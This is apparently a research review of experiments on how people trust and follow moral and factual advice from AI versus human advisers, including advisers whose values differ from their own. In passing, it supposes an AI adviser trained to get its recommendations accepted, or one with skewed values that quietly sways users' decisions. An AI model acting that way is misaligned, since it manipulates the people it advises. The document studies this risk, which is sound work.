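Economists have studied biased advisers mostly as people with something to gain. In the founding model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the adviser knows more than the person making the decision but prefers a different decision. The person discounts the advice because the adviser has a reason to exaggerate, so precise advice isn't credible. The adviser therefore reveals only a rough range for the truth, and the advice is more informative when the two want similar things. An AI adviser that reports what its own priorities favour does not exaggerate in this way, so the person could correct its advice by subtracting its bias. If developers trained it to get its recommendations accepted, the strategic model might fit better.

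Experiments suggest that people correct too little for an adviser's bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance, with advice from other students who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was too high. Cain's dissertation gives the averages. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested $16.48, and the students they advised estimated $14.21. When advisers had a hidden conflict of interest, the advice rose to $20.16 and the estimates to $16.81. When the conflict was disclosed, the advice rose further to $24.16 and the estimates to $18.14. Disclosure increased the estimators' average error from $5.14 to $6.69.

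The coin jars were a poor test of discounting, because even unbiased students undervalued the coins, so lowering an inflated figure could move an estimate away from the truth. In a follow-up, Cain therefore used house prices, about which advisers and estimators had better information. Estimators who knew of the adviser's conflict of interest discounted the advice significantly. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less than estimators who did not know, and that advisers whose conflict was disclosed had again exaggerated more.

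An AI adviser won't necessarily exaggerate its advice in response to a warning label, so a test that keeps the advice fixed is more relevant. Cain describes one in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up, some that it came from a person trying to push it down, some only that its source might have been trying to influence them, and some that it was random. Students' answers moved strongly towards the figures, and the warnings made no detectable difference. The sample was small for four kinds of warning, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

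Social pressure can make people more likely to follow an adviser who discloses a conflict of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice, one with clearly better prizes. When the adviser recommended the worse die for personal gain, 52% of people followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable turning it down, since refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to comply when they could choose in private or after a delay. People who consult a chatbot alone probably feel less of this pressure, so the 81% figure is a poor guide to how they would respond.

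Disclosing conflicts of interest did help in one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, but only when people saw biased and unbiased advice side by side, with both labelled and the bias obvious. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A difference in values gives people fewer clues than an obvious bias does, because the adviser may be sincere and nobody can look up the right answer afterwards.

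## Trust in an adviser's ability and trust in its morals

People can doubt an adviser's ability because it might get the facts or the odds wrong, or doubt its morals because it might be insincere or have the wrong priorities. They can easily have one of these doubts about an AI without the other. For example, someone may think a computer calculates better than any human expert and still see no reason to take moral guidance from it.

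### Trust and reliance

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will do a certain thing. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues point out in *Capable but Amoral?* (2022) that a person can rely on a sprinkler or on a neighbour to water the lawn. Many philosophers think that trust involves more than reliance and is possible only between people. A neighbour who knows they are trusted has an extra reason to turn up, which a sprinkler can't have. For economists, trusting someone means accepting the risk that they will take advantage, whereas relying on them means accepting the risk of an honest mistake.

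Tolmeijer and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers machines. They define trust as the belief that an adviser will help a person reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and could end badly. Reliance is acting on the advice. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by recording what they choose, and the two don't always match. A surgeon may distrust the hospital's software but follow it because there is no time to do anything else, or may trust it and never use it.

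Tolmeijer and colleagues measured trust with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire in which people rate how well various terms describe an adviser. Half of the terms concern capacity trust, the belief that the adviser is competent and reliable. The other half concern moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical and has integrity. People can tick "Does Not Fit" for any term that makes no sense for the adviser, and the score is the average of the remaining ratings. Without that option, the scores would not distinguish someone who thinks a program cannot be sincere or insincere from someone who thinks it is lying.

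### The drone-operator experiment

Tolmeijer and colleagues recruited 428 people online to play drone operators in a computer simulation. In one version, a terrorist drone with a bomb was approaching a full football stadium, and the player had to choose where to shoot it down. In the other, toxic gas was spreading from a chemical factory, and the player could fly gas masks to only one place. For each decision, players had 30 seconds to choose among three options. In one rescue example, the options were an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, or a 48% chance of saving 92. Reasonable people could disagree about which to choose, because the first option is the most likely to save anyone but saves only 28 people on average, compared with 44 for each of the others.

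Every participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert, in random order. Some participants received a recommendation from the expert, while others could veto a decision the expert had made. This difference had no detectable effect on trust or reliance, perhaps because it was small. In both versions the expert's choice was the default, and participants read that they were ultimately responsible.

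Participants trusted the AI's ability more than the human expert's (5.66 against 5.15, out of 7) but trusted its morals less (4.46 against 5.00). The gap for ability was larger relative to how much people's answers varied.

Many participants thought the moral terms did not apply to the AI. On average, about 121 participants ticked "Does Not Fit" for each moral term when rating the AI, compared with about 45 when rating the human. Overall trust was higher in the AI (5.36 against 5.11), but that score leaves out any terms a participant rejected, which for the AI were mostly moral ones. If ability and morals counted equally, the AI and the human would score about the same (5.06 and 5.08).

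The moral trust score may be misleading too. Someone who rejected every moral term has no ratings to average, yet the comparison includes all 428 participants, and Tolmeijer and colleagues do not explain how they scored such people. If they gave them zeros, that could explain why moral trust scores varied almost twice as much for the AI as for the human expert. It would also mean that the AI's low average partly reflects people who thought the question made no sense. For example, if 16% of participants had a zero, the others' average for the AI would be about 5.3, slightly higher than the human expert's score. This possibility makes the gap in moral trust less certain than the gap in capacity trust.

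The measure of reliance was how often participants chose an option other than the expert's.

| Decision | Went against the human expert | Went against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 52% |
| Second | 49% | 55% |
| Third | 46% | 39% |
| Fourth | 43% | 38% |

Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant difference between reliance on the human expert and on the AI in the first two decisions, and slightly more reliance on the AI in the last two. They conclude that people accept an AI's advice more often than a human's. That is a generous reading, because over all four decisions participants went against the human 47% of the time and the AI 46%. The significance tests are also puzzling, because the six-point gap in the second decision was not significant (p = 0.454) but the five-point gap in the fourth was (p < 0.001), although the same people made both decisions. The safest conclusion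 is that participants relied on the two experts about equally.

The figures also don't show how much influence either expert had. Participants did not record an answer before seeing the advice, and no group made the decisions without advice. A participant who ignored the expert and picked an option at random would still have matched the advice a third of the time.

The experiment's biggest limitation for studying moral misalignment is that neither expert ever gave clearly bad advice. Each twice recommended the option with the best chance of success and twice recommended the one with the best expected outcome. The researchers chose this design so that differences in performance would not affect the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that people will rely on an AI's defensible advice even when they have little trust in its morals, but it does not test whether they would rely on a morally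 misaligned adviser, such as one that recommended sending the gas masks to the richest group.

### The same simulation in India

Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants' belief in the AI's ability outweighed their doubts about its morals. A follow-up experiment in *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) makes this explanation less convincing. It compared 351 people from OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, with 302 people from India. The OECD participants thought the AI more capable and the human more moral, as in the first experiment. The Indian participants trusted the human more, and the two groups differed most on capacity trust.

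In both groups, however, participants relied on the human and AI experts about equally. If capacity trust drove reliance, the Indian participants should have followed the human expert more often. Perhaps participants' opinions of the expert hardly mattered because they had 30 seconds to decide and a default was already selected. The comparison between countries is less certain because the researchers recruited the two groups on different websites, so the groups may have differed in more than nationality.

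### Lower trust in AI moral advisers

The drone decisions involved a lot of arithmetic, which people may expect a computer to do well. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, used dilemmas that required almost no calculation. They ran four studies in the UK with 2,604 people in total.

In the first, 1,008 participants each read two dilemmas. In one, people are hiding from enemy soldiers, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find the others. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas from six patients to a room with one. Participants gave their own view and then saw an adviser's recommendation with a one-sentence justification. Utilitarian advisers appealed to the greater good, and deontological advisers to the duty not to kill. Half of the participants read that the advisers were human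 experts and half that they were AI systems, but the advice was the same.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones and were less willing to trust them on other issues. The second study, with 1,030 people, found the same. Ratings of the AI still tended to be above the middle of the scale, so participants did not necessarily distrust it.

Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less than deontological ones in dilemmas like the crying baby, where the death is the means of saving the others, but more in dilemmas like the gas, where it is a side effect. This largely matched participants' own views, as about 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas, compared with 42% in the others. Agreement with the advice strongly predicted trust. When Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants trusted utilitarian advisers only slightly less than deontological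 ones in both kinds of dilemma. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore similarly found that people's trust in an AI's moral verdicts depended partly on how well the verdicts fitted their existing beliefs.

The second study added dilemmas in which nobody dies. In one, a woman has planned to spend a week rebuilding houses for charity, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. Two thirds of participants favoured the person close by in such cases, and they trusted advisers who said the same. Participants trusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice less in these dilemmas, but this difference disappeared once the analysis took into account whether participants and advisers agreed.

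Participants penalized human advisers as well as AI advisers for giving utilitarian advice. In the second study's sacrificial dilemmas, the penalty was larger for humans after allowing for agreement. Myers and Everett suggest that people may expect an AI to be utilitarian, and participants were indeed more surprised when it was not.

Their last study, in which 377 participants compared four advisers, supports this. Each adviser had judged three versions of a dilemma in which a man can stop a bomb from killing his colleagues only by killing one of them. Asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants picked the one who always recommended the killing. They most trusted the adviser who never recommended it, and least trusted the one who changed the recommendation when a woman replaced the man but not when the number of people at risk rose from 5 to about 1,000. Language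 models sometimes change their verdicts over equally irrelevant details, but someone who asks about a dilemma only once couldn't notice this.

Myers and Everett did not test whether the advice changed people's moral judgements, but *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) did, with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants also trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Their moral judgements still moved towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that AI advice affected choices in moral dilemmas about as much as human advice did.

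### Who people hold responsible

Tolmeijer and colleagues also asked participants to rate how morally responsible each party was for the harm, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The human expert averaged 4.39 and the AI 2.64. Participants seem to have shifted some of the responsibility to the people and companies behind the AI, rating its programmer 3.69 and its seller 3.81. They rated themselves equally responsible with either expert, but the simulation had repeatedly reminded them that the outcome was their responsibility.

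Indian participants in the follow-up held the AI, its programmer and its producer much more responsible. Agrawal suggests that they may have thought responsibility belonged to a whole group that includes the AI, but this is hard to assess because there is so little earlier research on Indian participants.

Other people may judge a decision more harshly if it followed an AI's advice. In both of Myers and Everett's larger studies, participants said they would blame someone more for following an AI's recommendation than for following the same recommendation from a human. A doctor or manager might therefore ignore good advice from an AI, or follow it without mentioning where it came from. Tolmeijer and colleagues worry that if nobody thinks the AI is responsible, a person with little real control over a decision may become the scapegoat for it.

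### Inferring morals from intelligence

Trust in an adviser's ability and trust in its morals are separate beliefs, but one can affect the other. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether people think a more intelligent AI is also more moral. In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Each began with very low intelligence and gained superhuman intelligence through a scientific breakthrough. The story mentioned no change in morals, but ratings of morality on a seven-point scale rose by about 0.2 points for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI. Trust also rose for OmegaAI, but not for Tom.

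This is consistent with the drone experiment, in which participants thought the AI more capable but less moral. An AI can seem less moral than a human and still seem more moral than a less intelligent AI.

Inferring an AI's morals from its intelligence is risky because an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, according to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to develop. Some philosophers disagree, and think a more intelligent agent would be better at discovering moral truths and would be moved by them. Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable models currently tend to be closer to human moral intuitions, but they attribute this mostly to deliberate safety training. People who infer morals from intelligence may therefore be roughly right for the wrong reason, and would misjudge a capable model that had not had that training.

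A capable adviser's bias already affects decisions more, because people give its advice more weight. If they also take its ability as a sign of good morals, they will be less likely to look for a bias. However, these participants read descriptions of imaginary agents and received no advice from them. In some of the pilot studies, participants also rated the more intelligent AI as more dangerous, so a higher moral rating did not end their worries.

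### Advice from an AI and from an ethicist

When people judge the advice itself, AI does much better. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. The researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, one of Appiah's replies as a style example and had it answer the same letters. All the letters had appeared after the model's release, so its training data could not have included Appiah's answers.

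In a pilot study, 187 people compared or rated the replies from GPT-4 and Appiah without knowing who had written them. The participants were members of the public, business students, and a small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Usefulness ratings did not clearly differ between GPT-4 and Appiah. Participants who had to choose preferred GPT-4's reply 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among the public, at almost 60%. The experts chose GPT-4's reply 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

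Meincke and colleagues cite three earlier studies with similar results. Howe and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of professional columnists and could not tell which was which. In a study by Aharoni and colleagues (2024), people rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of philosophy undergraduates, although they could tell the two apart. Dillion and colleagues found that people thought GPT-4o's moral advice was better than Appiah's. The researchers did not tell participants in any of these studies which advice came from an AI.

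The main experiment by Meincke and colleagues tested how people choose when they know which advice comes from an AI. Its 642 participants each saw five of the dilemmas. One group saw no advice and said whether they would rather have it from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read the human and AI replies with their sources labelled and chose the AI's in 46.8%. A third group read the same replies without labels and chose the AI's in 53.7%.

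Acceptance of AI was 27% in the first group and 47% in the second, which saw good advice, but the two groups also answered different questions. The first group said whom they would want to ask, and the second said which reply was more useful to the reader. Someone can find an AI's reply more useful and still prefer to ask a human. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the different wording may explain some of the increase.

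The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the difference of about seven percentage points between them is a fair measure of the labels' effect. Participants also rated each reply from 1 to 7, and the fitted averages suggest that the labels raised the human expert's ratings at least as much as they lowered the AI's, so the difference is not necessarily a penalty for AI.

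| Average usefulness | Sources hidden | Sources shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's replies | 5.05 | 4.90 |
| Appiah's replies | 4.94 | 5.18 |

The drop for GPT-4 is small enough to be due to chance. What looks like an aversion to AI may therefore partly be respect for a human expert, and the label might matter less if the alternative were advice from a friend or a stranger.

The quality of each reply also mattered. In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants who had read the AI's advice favoured the AI less than the first group, who had read no advice. These dilemmas were less emotional than the others, such as whether one may move beach gear left unattended. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice had been more abstract.

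### Why the results differ

A label probably influences people most when they have little other information. The group that saw no advice had only the labels "human expert" and "AI" to judge by, and strongly preferred the human. Those who read full replies could judge the arguments, and the labels made a much smaller difference. The amount of advice in Myers and Everett's 2025 studies was in between. Participants saw a verdict and one sentence of general principle, which gave them few ways to tell a thoughtful adviser from a crude one. None of these experiments varied the amount of advice while keeping the question the same, so this explanation has not been tested directly.

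The task matters too. Capacity seems relevant to weighing an 83% chance of saving 34 people against a 51% chance of saving 87, and it's easy to think a machine would be good at that. It seems irrelevant to deciding whether to smother a baby. Myers and Everett also measured trust with a single question about how trustworthy the adviser was, so someone who thought the AI brilliant but amoral had to combine both opinions in one rating. After a dilemma about killing, morals probably counted for more. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an experiment suggesting that trust depends more on whether an AI's communication style suits the seriousness of the situation than on whether it is friendly or logical.

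People's trust in an adviser can differ from their willingness to follow its advice. When they rate their trust, they are judging the adviser, including what it might recommend in other cases, whereas the decision to follow advice concerns only the case at hand. In the 2025 studies, people who agreed with an AI's recommendation were less confident that they would agree with it again than people who agreed with a human's. They could therefore accept the advice and still give the adviser a low rating without contradicting themselves.

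People may also follow advice without crediting the adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who followed its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Some would no doubt have reached the same decision alone, while others may have adopted a reason because the robot's advice suggested it, and their explanations would look the same in both cases.

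## Whether people discount an adviser whose values differ from theirs

People discount a morally misaligned adviser when they give its advice less weight because of its values. Whether they do this depends a good deal on whether and how they learn its values, which they rarely know in advance when the adviser is an AI. They may infer the values from its recommendations, for example if it keeps passing over patients with children. Someone may tell them, perhaps by revealing whose judgements the developers used to train it, or they may never find out.

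People choosing between two advisers clearly prefer the one whose values are closer to theirs. Once they have a recommendation, they seem much less resistant to an adviser whose values differ, and that adviser can still change more of their decisions than a like-minded one would. Some resistance is sensible, but the earlier example of caring for an ailing father showed that refusing to listen can add far more error than a modest bias does.

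### When the difference shows in the recommendations

*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests this most directly. Online workers faced dilemmas about who should get a kidney. Some received no AI recommendations, some received them from an AI with values similar to their own, and others from an AI with dissimilar values. The dissimilar AI had the larger overall effect on decisions. But when the AI and a participant disagreed, the participant was more likely to change their decision if the AI had similar values.

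These results are compatible because the number of decisions an adviser changes depends both on how often it disagrees with people and on how often they then give way. The factual predictions that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied followed the same pattern. When people disagreed with the machine that made unusual errors, they gave way less often than they did with the humanlike one, but the machine with unusual errors changed more decisions overall.

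The pattern in the kidney experiment does not show that participants held the dissimilar AI's values against it, because the same pattern would appear if they had ignored those values. Suppose someone judges ten pairs of patients and responds to disagreement in the same way whatever the adviser's values. Two pairs are close calls, on which they switch to the adviser's choice 40% of the time when it disagrees. The other eight seem clear to them, and there they switch 10% of the time. An adviser with similar values disagrees only about the two close calls, so it changes 0.8 decisions on average, a switch rate of 40%. An adviser with different values disagrees about both close calls and four of the clear cases, so it changes 1.2 decisions on average, a switch rate of 20%.

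Narayanan and colleagues' own analysis fits this explanation. They conclude that the similar AI's advantage came from the values its recommendations displayed, not from participants perceiving it as similar. In a later dissertation, *Building Human-Aware AI*, Narayanan (2026) adds that people relied more on an AI whose recommendations matched their values, but not on one that merely claimed to share them. If participants did not think one AI was more like-minded than the other, they could hardly have consciously discounted the other for its values. They may have vaguely sensed that its advice was odd, or they may have judged each recommendation on its merits.

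A cleaner test would keep the disagreement the same for both groups. One group would first see a series of recommendations from an adviser with values similar to theirs, and the other from an adviser with different values. Both groups would then judge the same new pair of patients, and the adviser would recommend against each person's first answer. If people who gave the same first answer switched more often in one group, the difference would have to come from what they had learned about the adviser.

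The factual predictions give some idea of where the resistance comes from. When the machine with humanlike errors contradicted people, they switched about 47% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. For the machine with unusual errors, the figures were about 36% and 12%. The gap between the machines was twice as large for wrong answers as for right ones. That makes sense, because the unusual machine's mistakes were on questions that most people find easy. People's accuracy improved slightly more with the unusual machine than with the humanlike one.

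People would presumably be similarly resistant to a moral adviser that recommended something nearly everyone finds outrageous. However, current models mostly agree with people on easy moral questions and differ from them on divisive ones, where an unwelcome recommendation does not look like an obvious mistake. People may therefore have little reason to be suspicious when the adviser's values differ from theirs.

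### Value similarity and trust

Other researchers have measured how much people trust advisers with similar values, but not whether they follow the advice. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, had 89 people aged 22 to 32 plan a hostage rescue with five AI agents. A questionnaire first ranked ten values, such as security, power and benevolence, for each participant. The researchers then built one agent around the participant's top two values, another around the next two, and so on. All five agents reported finding traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. An agent built around security and self-direction left the choice of equipment to the participant, but urged them to hand the kidnapper over to the police.

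This attempt to control similarity failed because participants rated the agent built around their third and fourth values as more similar to themselves than the one built around their top two. The researchers therefore dropped the intended ranking and compared participants' ratings of each agent's similarity with their ratings of how much they trusted it. The two ratings had a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and rated similarity accounted for 31% of the variation in trust.

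That is a moderately strong link, but it does not show that similar values cause trust. The same person gave both ratings in quick succession, and someone who liked an agent might have scored it highly on both. The failed manipulation may be more informative, because if people cannot tell from a few sentences which adviser shares their highest priorities, they will struggle to discount an adviser that does not share them.

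Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) controlled agreement more successfully in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a pilot study for DARPA, the US military's research agency. They asked 263 people with no medical training whom to treat first in four emergencies. Participants then saw closely matching cases in which an artificial decision-maker had made either the equivalent choice or the opposite one. If a participant had chosen between a child and another casualty, for instance, the matching case involved a different child with a different injury.

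Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%. If half of participants reached a given level of trust in a decision-maker that disagreed with them, about 65% would reach it in one that agreed. The correlation between agreement and trust was small, at 0.15 among the 218 people recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among the 45 recruited on Mechanical Turk. The trust survey also included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, so part of the link between agreement and trust comes from how trust was measured.

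Some participants also saw explanations of the decision-maker's choices. In Smith and colleagues' statistical model, leaving out the explanation lowered trust more when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The model therefore does not support their suggestion that explanations helped most when the participant already agreed. A misaligned adviser might still regain some trust by explaining itself, which chatbots do readily.

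### When people know about the difference beforehand

People can also learn about an adviser's values before they get any advice. *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) tested whether those values matter as much for AI advisers as for human ones. In the first experiment, 145 people read statements on social issues from two advisers, one conservative and one more open. For about half the participants, both advisers were AIs, and for the rest both were human. Participants identified the adviser closer to their own views. They then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources, rated how willing they would be to ask each adviser, and chose whose advice they would rather adopt.

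Both groups strongly preferred the like-minded adviser. The preference was about 0.8 standard deviations above zero for asking for advice and 0.9 for adopting it, and it did not clearly differ between AIs and humans.

The second experiment used a broader measure of values and separated questions of fact from questions of value. Another 116 people completed a questionnaire and then saw charts comparing their values with those of two advisers, one with similar values and one with different values. They again preferred the adviser with similar values. In value judgements, this preference was weaker for AI advisers than for human ones, but in factual judgements there was no clear difference. This contrast is well supported for whose advice people would adopt (p = 0.006), but the evidence is borderline for whom they would ask (p = 0.053).

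Li and Xu suggest that a question about values reminds people that an AI has no real values, which makes a match seem less important. They warn that people may be less vigilant with an AI where its values matter most. This is plausible, but another result suggests that people were not checking for bias at all. Averaged over AI and human advisers, the preference for adopting a like-minded adviser's advice was about as strong in factual judgements as in value judgements. Since it was weaker for AIs in value judgements, people must have cared less about an AI's values when the question was about values than when it was about facts. Anyone correcting for biased values would do the opposite, so participants may just have liked advisers who resembled them.

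The set-up also encouraged a strong preference. Participants were all under 30, the scenarios were imaginary, and participants had to choose between two advisers when they knew little about them except their values. People who would happily have followed either adviser could still have chosen the one whose values were closer to their own every time. A forced choice shows which adviser people rank higher, but not how much they would discount the other if it were the only one available. Park and colleagues let participants turn down every adviser, but they too recorded only whom people chose.

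A description of an adviser's values mattered a lot to Li and Xu's participants, but an AI's claim to share people's values had no effect in Narayanan's experiment. This may be because people who can read actual recommendations have less need of a description. They may also trust an AI's claims about itself less than a researcher's chart.

Telling people that an adviser is morally suspect should be a stronger warning than showing them that its values differ from theirs. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) reports three online experiments that gave people such a warning, with answers analysed from 1,593 US residents who had passed a comprehension check. Each participant imagined having to favour a friend or a stranger. The scenarios involved a recruiter choosing between a friend and a stranger who seemed better suited to the job, a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid,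 and a health official deciding who got the next place on a kidney list.

An adviser then told each participant that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable. The software picked the verdict at random, and participants were assured that nobody would ever learn whether they had followed it. Participants rated their preference from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger), and the researchers counted any rating below 50 as choosing the friend.

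| Adviser | Effect of the advice on the rating (points) | Chose the friend when the adviser called it unacceptable | Chose the friend when the adviser called it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| AI based on impartial humans | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
| AI with an unknown basis | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| AI based on convicted criminals | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 | 28% | 27% |

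Participants almost completely ignored the human criminal's advice. But they followed the AI based on criminals' judgements somewhat more than the one based on impartial people's, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Although the experiments detected no reduction in the AI's influence after the warning, they cannot rule out a moderate one. Combining the two estimates' standard errors gives a 95% interval for the warning's effect that runs from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 14, and a drop of 5 points would be more than a third of the AI's original influence. The experiments do rule out a reaction like the one to the human criminal.

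A weakness of the comparison between the AI and the human criminal is that the researchers ran the AI conditions first and the human ones afterwards, instead of randomly assigning participants to an AI or human adviser. But the difference in influence was about 16 points, and they collected all the data within a month, so it seems unlikely that the two groups just happened to differ that much.

It is unclear why the warning worked for the human and not for the AI. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people followed the AI whose basis was unknown because its advice relieved them of a hard choice. The human criminal offered the same relief, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Participants may have assumed that nobody would release an ethical adviser without checking it, or that combining many people's judgements would remove their individual faults. Also, neither verdict would have confirmed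 a suspicion that the AI had bad values, because decent people disagree about how far one may favour a friend.

The warning was also too vague for participants to correct the advice in a particular direction. They could only have given it less weight, because they weren't told whether criminals would be too quick or too slow to approve of favouring a friend. A better test of announced misalignment would tell participants how the AI's values differ, for example that it puts more weight on loyalty than most people do. Even that might not help much, since Cain's warnings about the direction of a bias made no detectable difference to students' factual estimates.

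Preliminary findings in *Following AI or Humans?* suggest that people override rule-based ethical advice more often when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a human, with no such difference for advice based on empathy. The researchers attribute this to how similar people feel to the adviser. That feeling may depend more on the adviser being human than on shared priorities, so an AI could share all of a person's values and still seem unlike them.

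### When nobody points out the difference

Most people who ask a chatbot a moral question don't get a chart of its values or a warning, and one answer reveals little about those values. Suppose that half of all advisers share a person's values and disagree with them 20% of the time, while the other half don't and disagree 60% of the time. If an adviser agrees with the person once, the chance that it doesn't share their values is still one in three. After one disagreement, the chance is 75%, and after three disagreements in five consultations, it is about 87%. To learn even this much, the person would have to form an opinion before reading each answer and keep count, which few people are likely to do.

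Chan, Conitzer and colleagues (2020) came fairly close to testing the case where people don't notice that an adviser's values differ from theirs in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Participants judged whether patients should receive a kidney and got feedback on their decision-making that seemed to come from an AI but was random. The researchers found some evidence that this feedback influenced participants' judgements, and its effects differed from those of feedback that seemed to come from human experts.

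An AI with no moral view can therefore sway people. But unlike random feedback, misaligned advice has a consistent direction, which an attentive person could notice.

*Zombies in the Loop?* provides another partial test, using an AI adviser whose basis for its advice was unknown. The advice shifted ratings by 11 points and had a borderline effect on which person participants chose (p = 0.058). These participants knew that they did not know where the advice came from, whereas someone who has not noticed that their adviser is misaligned may wrongly believe that it shares their values, and would then have even less reason to discount its advice.

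Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have judged differently without the advice. Depending on the adviser and the verdict, 21 to 26% said they would have, while 51 to 60% thought most other participants would have. The researchers see a risk of self-deception, since people may believe a decision is their own when they largely adopted it from a machine.

The figures on actual choices make this less clear. Reversing the AI's verdict changed the share who chose the friend by 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the AI's description. More people than that may have been affected, because advice can move people in opposite directions and some may have shifted their rating without crossing the midpoint. Still, the share who admitted to some influence, a quarter, is not obviously too low. Participants may have been roughly right about themselves but overestimated the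 influence on others. The study also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many people each verdict moved.

An AI can also influence people whose values differ from its own without making a moral recommendation. Narayanan's dissertation reports that predictions from an AI can affect people's ethical preferences, and do so more strongly than predictions from humans. If a surgeon sees only an AI's forecast of how long each patient will live after a transplant, the surgeon has no recommendation to disagree with. But the choice to forecast survival rather than, say, how many children will keep a parent already favors one consideration.

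None of these experiments gives the same systematically skewed moral advice to two groups, only one of which knows about the skew. That comparison would measure how much knowing about the skew makes people discount the adviser. Without it, researchers can show that unexplained or meaningless advice influences people, but not how much of that influence depends on people failing to notice whose values the advice reflects.

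### Ability and values in the same experiment

A capable adviser is a particular concern because people might accept its values along with its expertise. To test this, researchers would have to vary an adviser's ability and values independently. The moral experiments above varied the adviser's values, description or type, but not its ability.

The closest evidence is about facts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues varied how accurate their machines were and how humanlike the machines' errors were. Some machines were only as accurate as the majority of people, while others were right 84% of the time. Participants first answered 25 questions with feedback after each one, so they could learn how good the machine was. They then answered another 25 without feedback after each one, earning a small bonus for each correct answer and losing the same amount for each wrong one.

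In the part with feedback, the fitted results for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend show how the two factors combine. Each figure is the net change towards the machine's answer.

| Machine | Switch rate | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate, humanlike errors | 33% | 7% |
| 60% accurate, unusual errors | 19% | 12% |
| 84% accurate, humanlike errors | 52% | 15% |
| 84% accurate, unusual errors | 37% | 20% |

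Higher accuracy made up for the unusual errors. When people disagreed with the machine, they switched to its answer about as often if it was accurate with unusual errors (37%) as if it was less accurate with humanlike errors (33%), and the accurate machine changed more than twice as many decisions. The statistical model assumes that accuracy raises the switch rate by the same number of percentage points regardless of error type, so the table cannot show whether people forgive unusual errors more readily in an accurate machine.

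If moral advice worked the same way, a capable adviser with unfamiliar values would influence people more than a mediocre one that shared theirs. That is very uncertain, because the finding is about errors rather than values. Participants could also see the right answers and learn to follow the accurate machine. Nobody can show people who was right about a moral dilemma, so they would have to judge the adviser's ability by something else, such as how well it writes or how much it knows about medicine.

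People also have trouble judging an adviser's competence separately from its values. Participants rated the machine with unusual errors as about six percentage points less accurate than the humanlike one, although the two were equally accurate. Li and Xu's participants preferred a like-minded adviser even on factual questions. Myers and Everett found that people judged an AI to be more moral when it became more intelligent. Describing an adviser as capable in an experiment might therefore also change what participants believe about its values, and vice versa.

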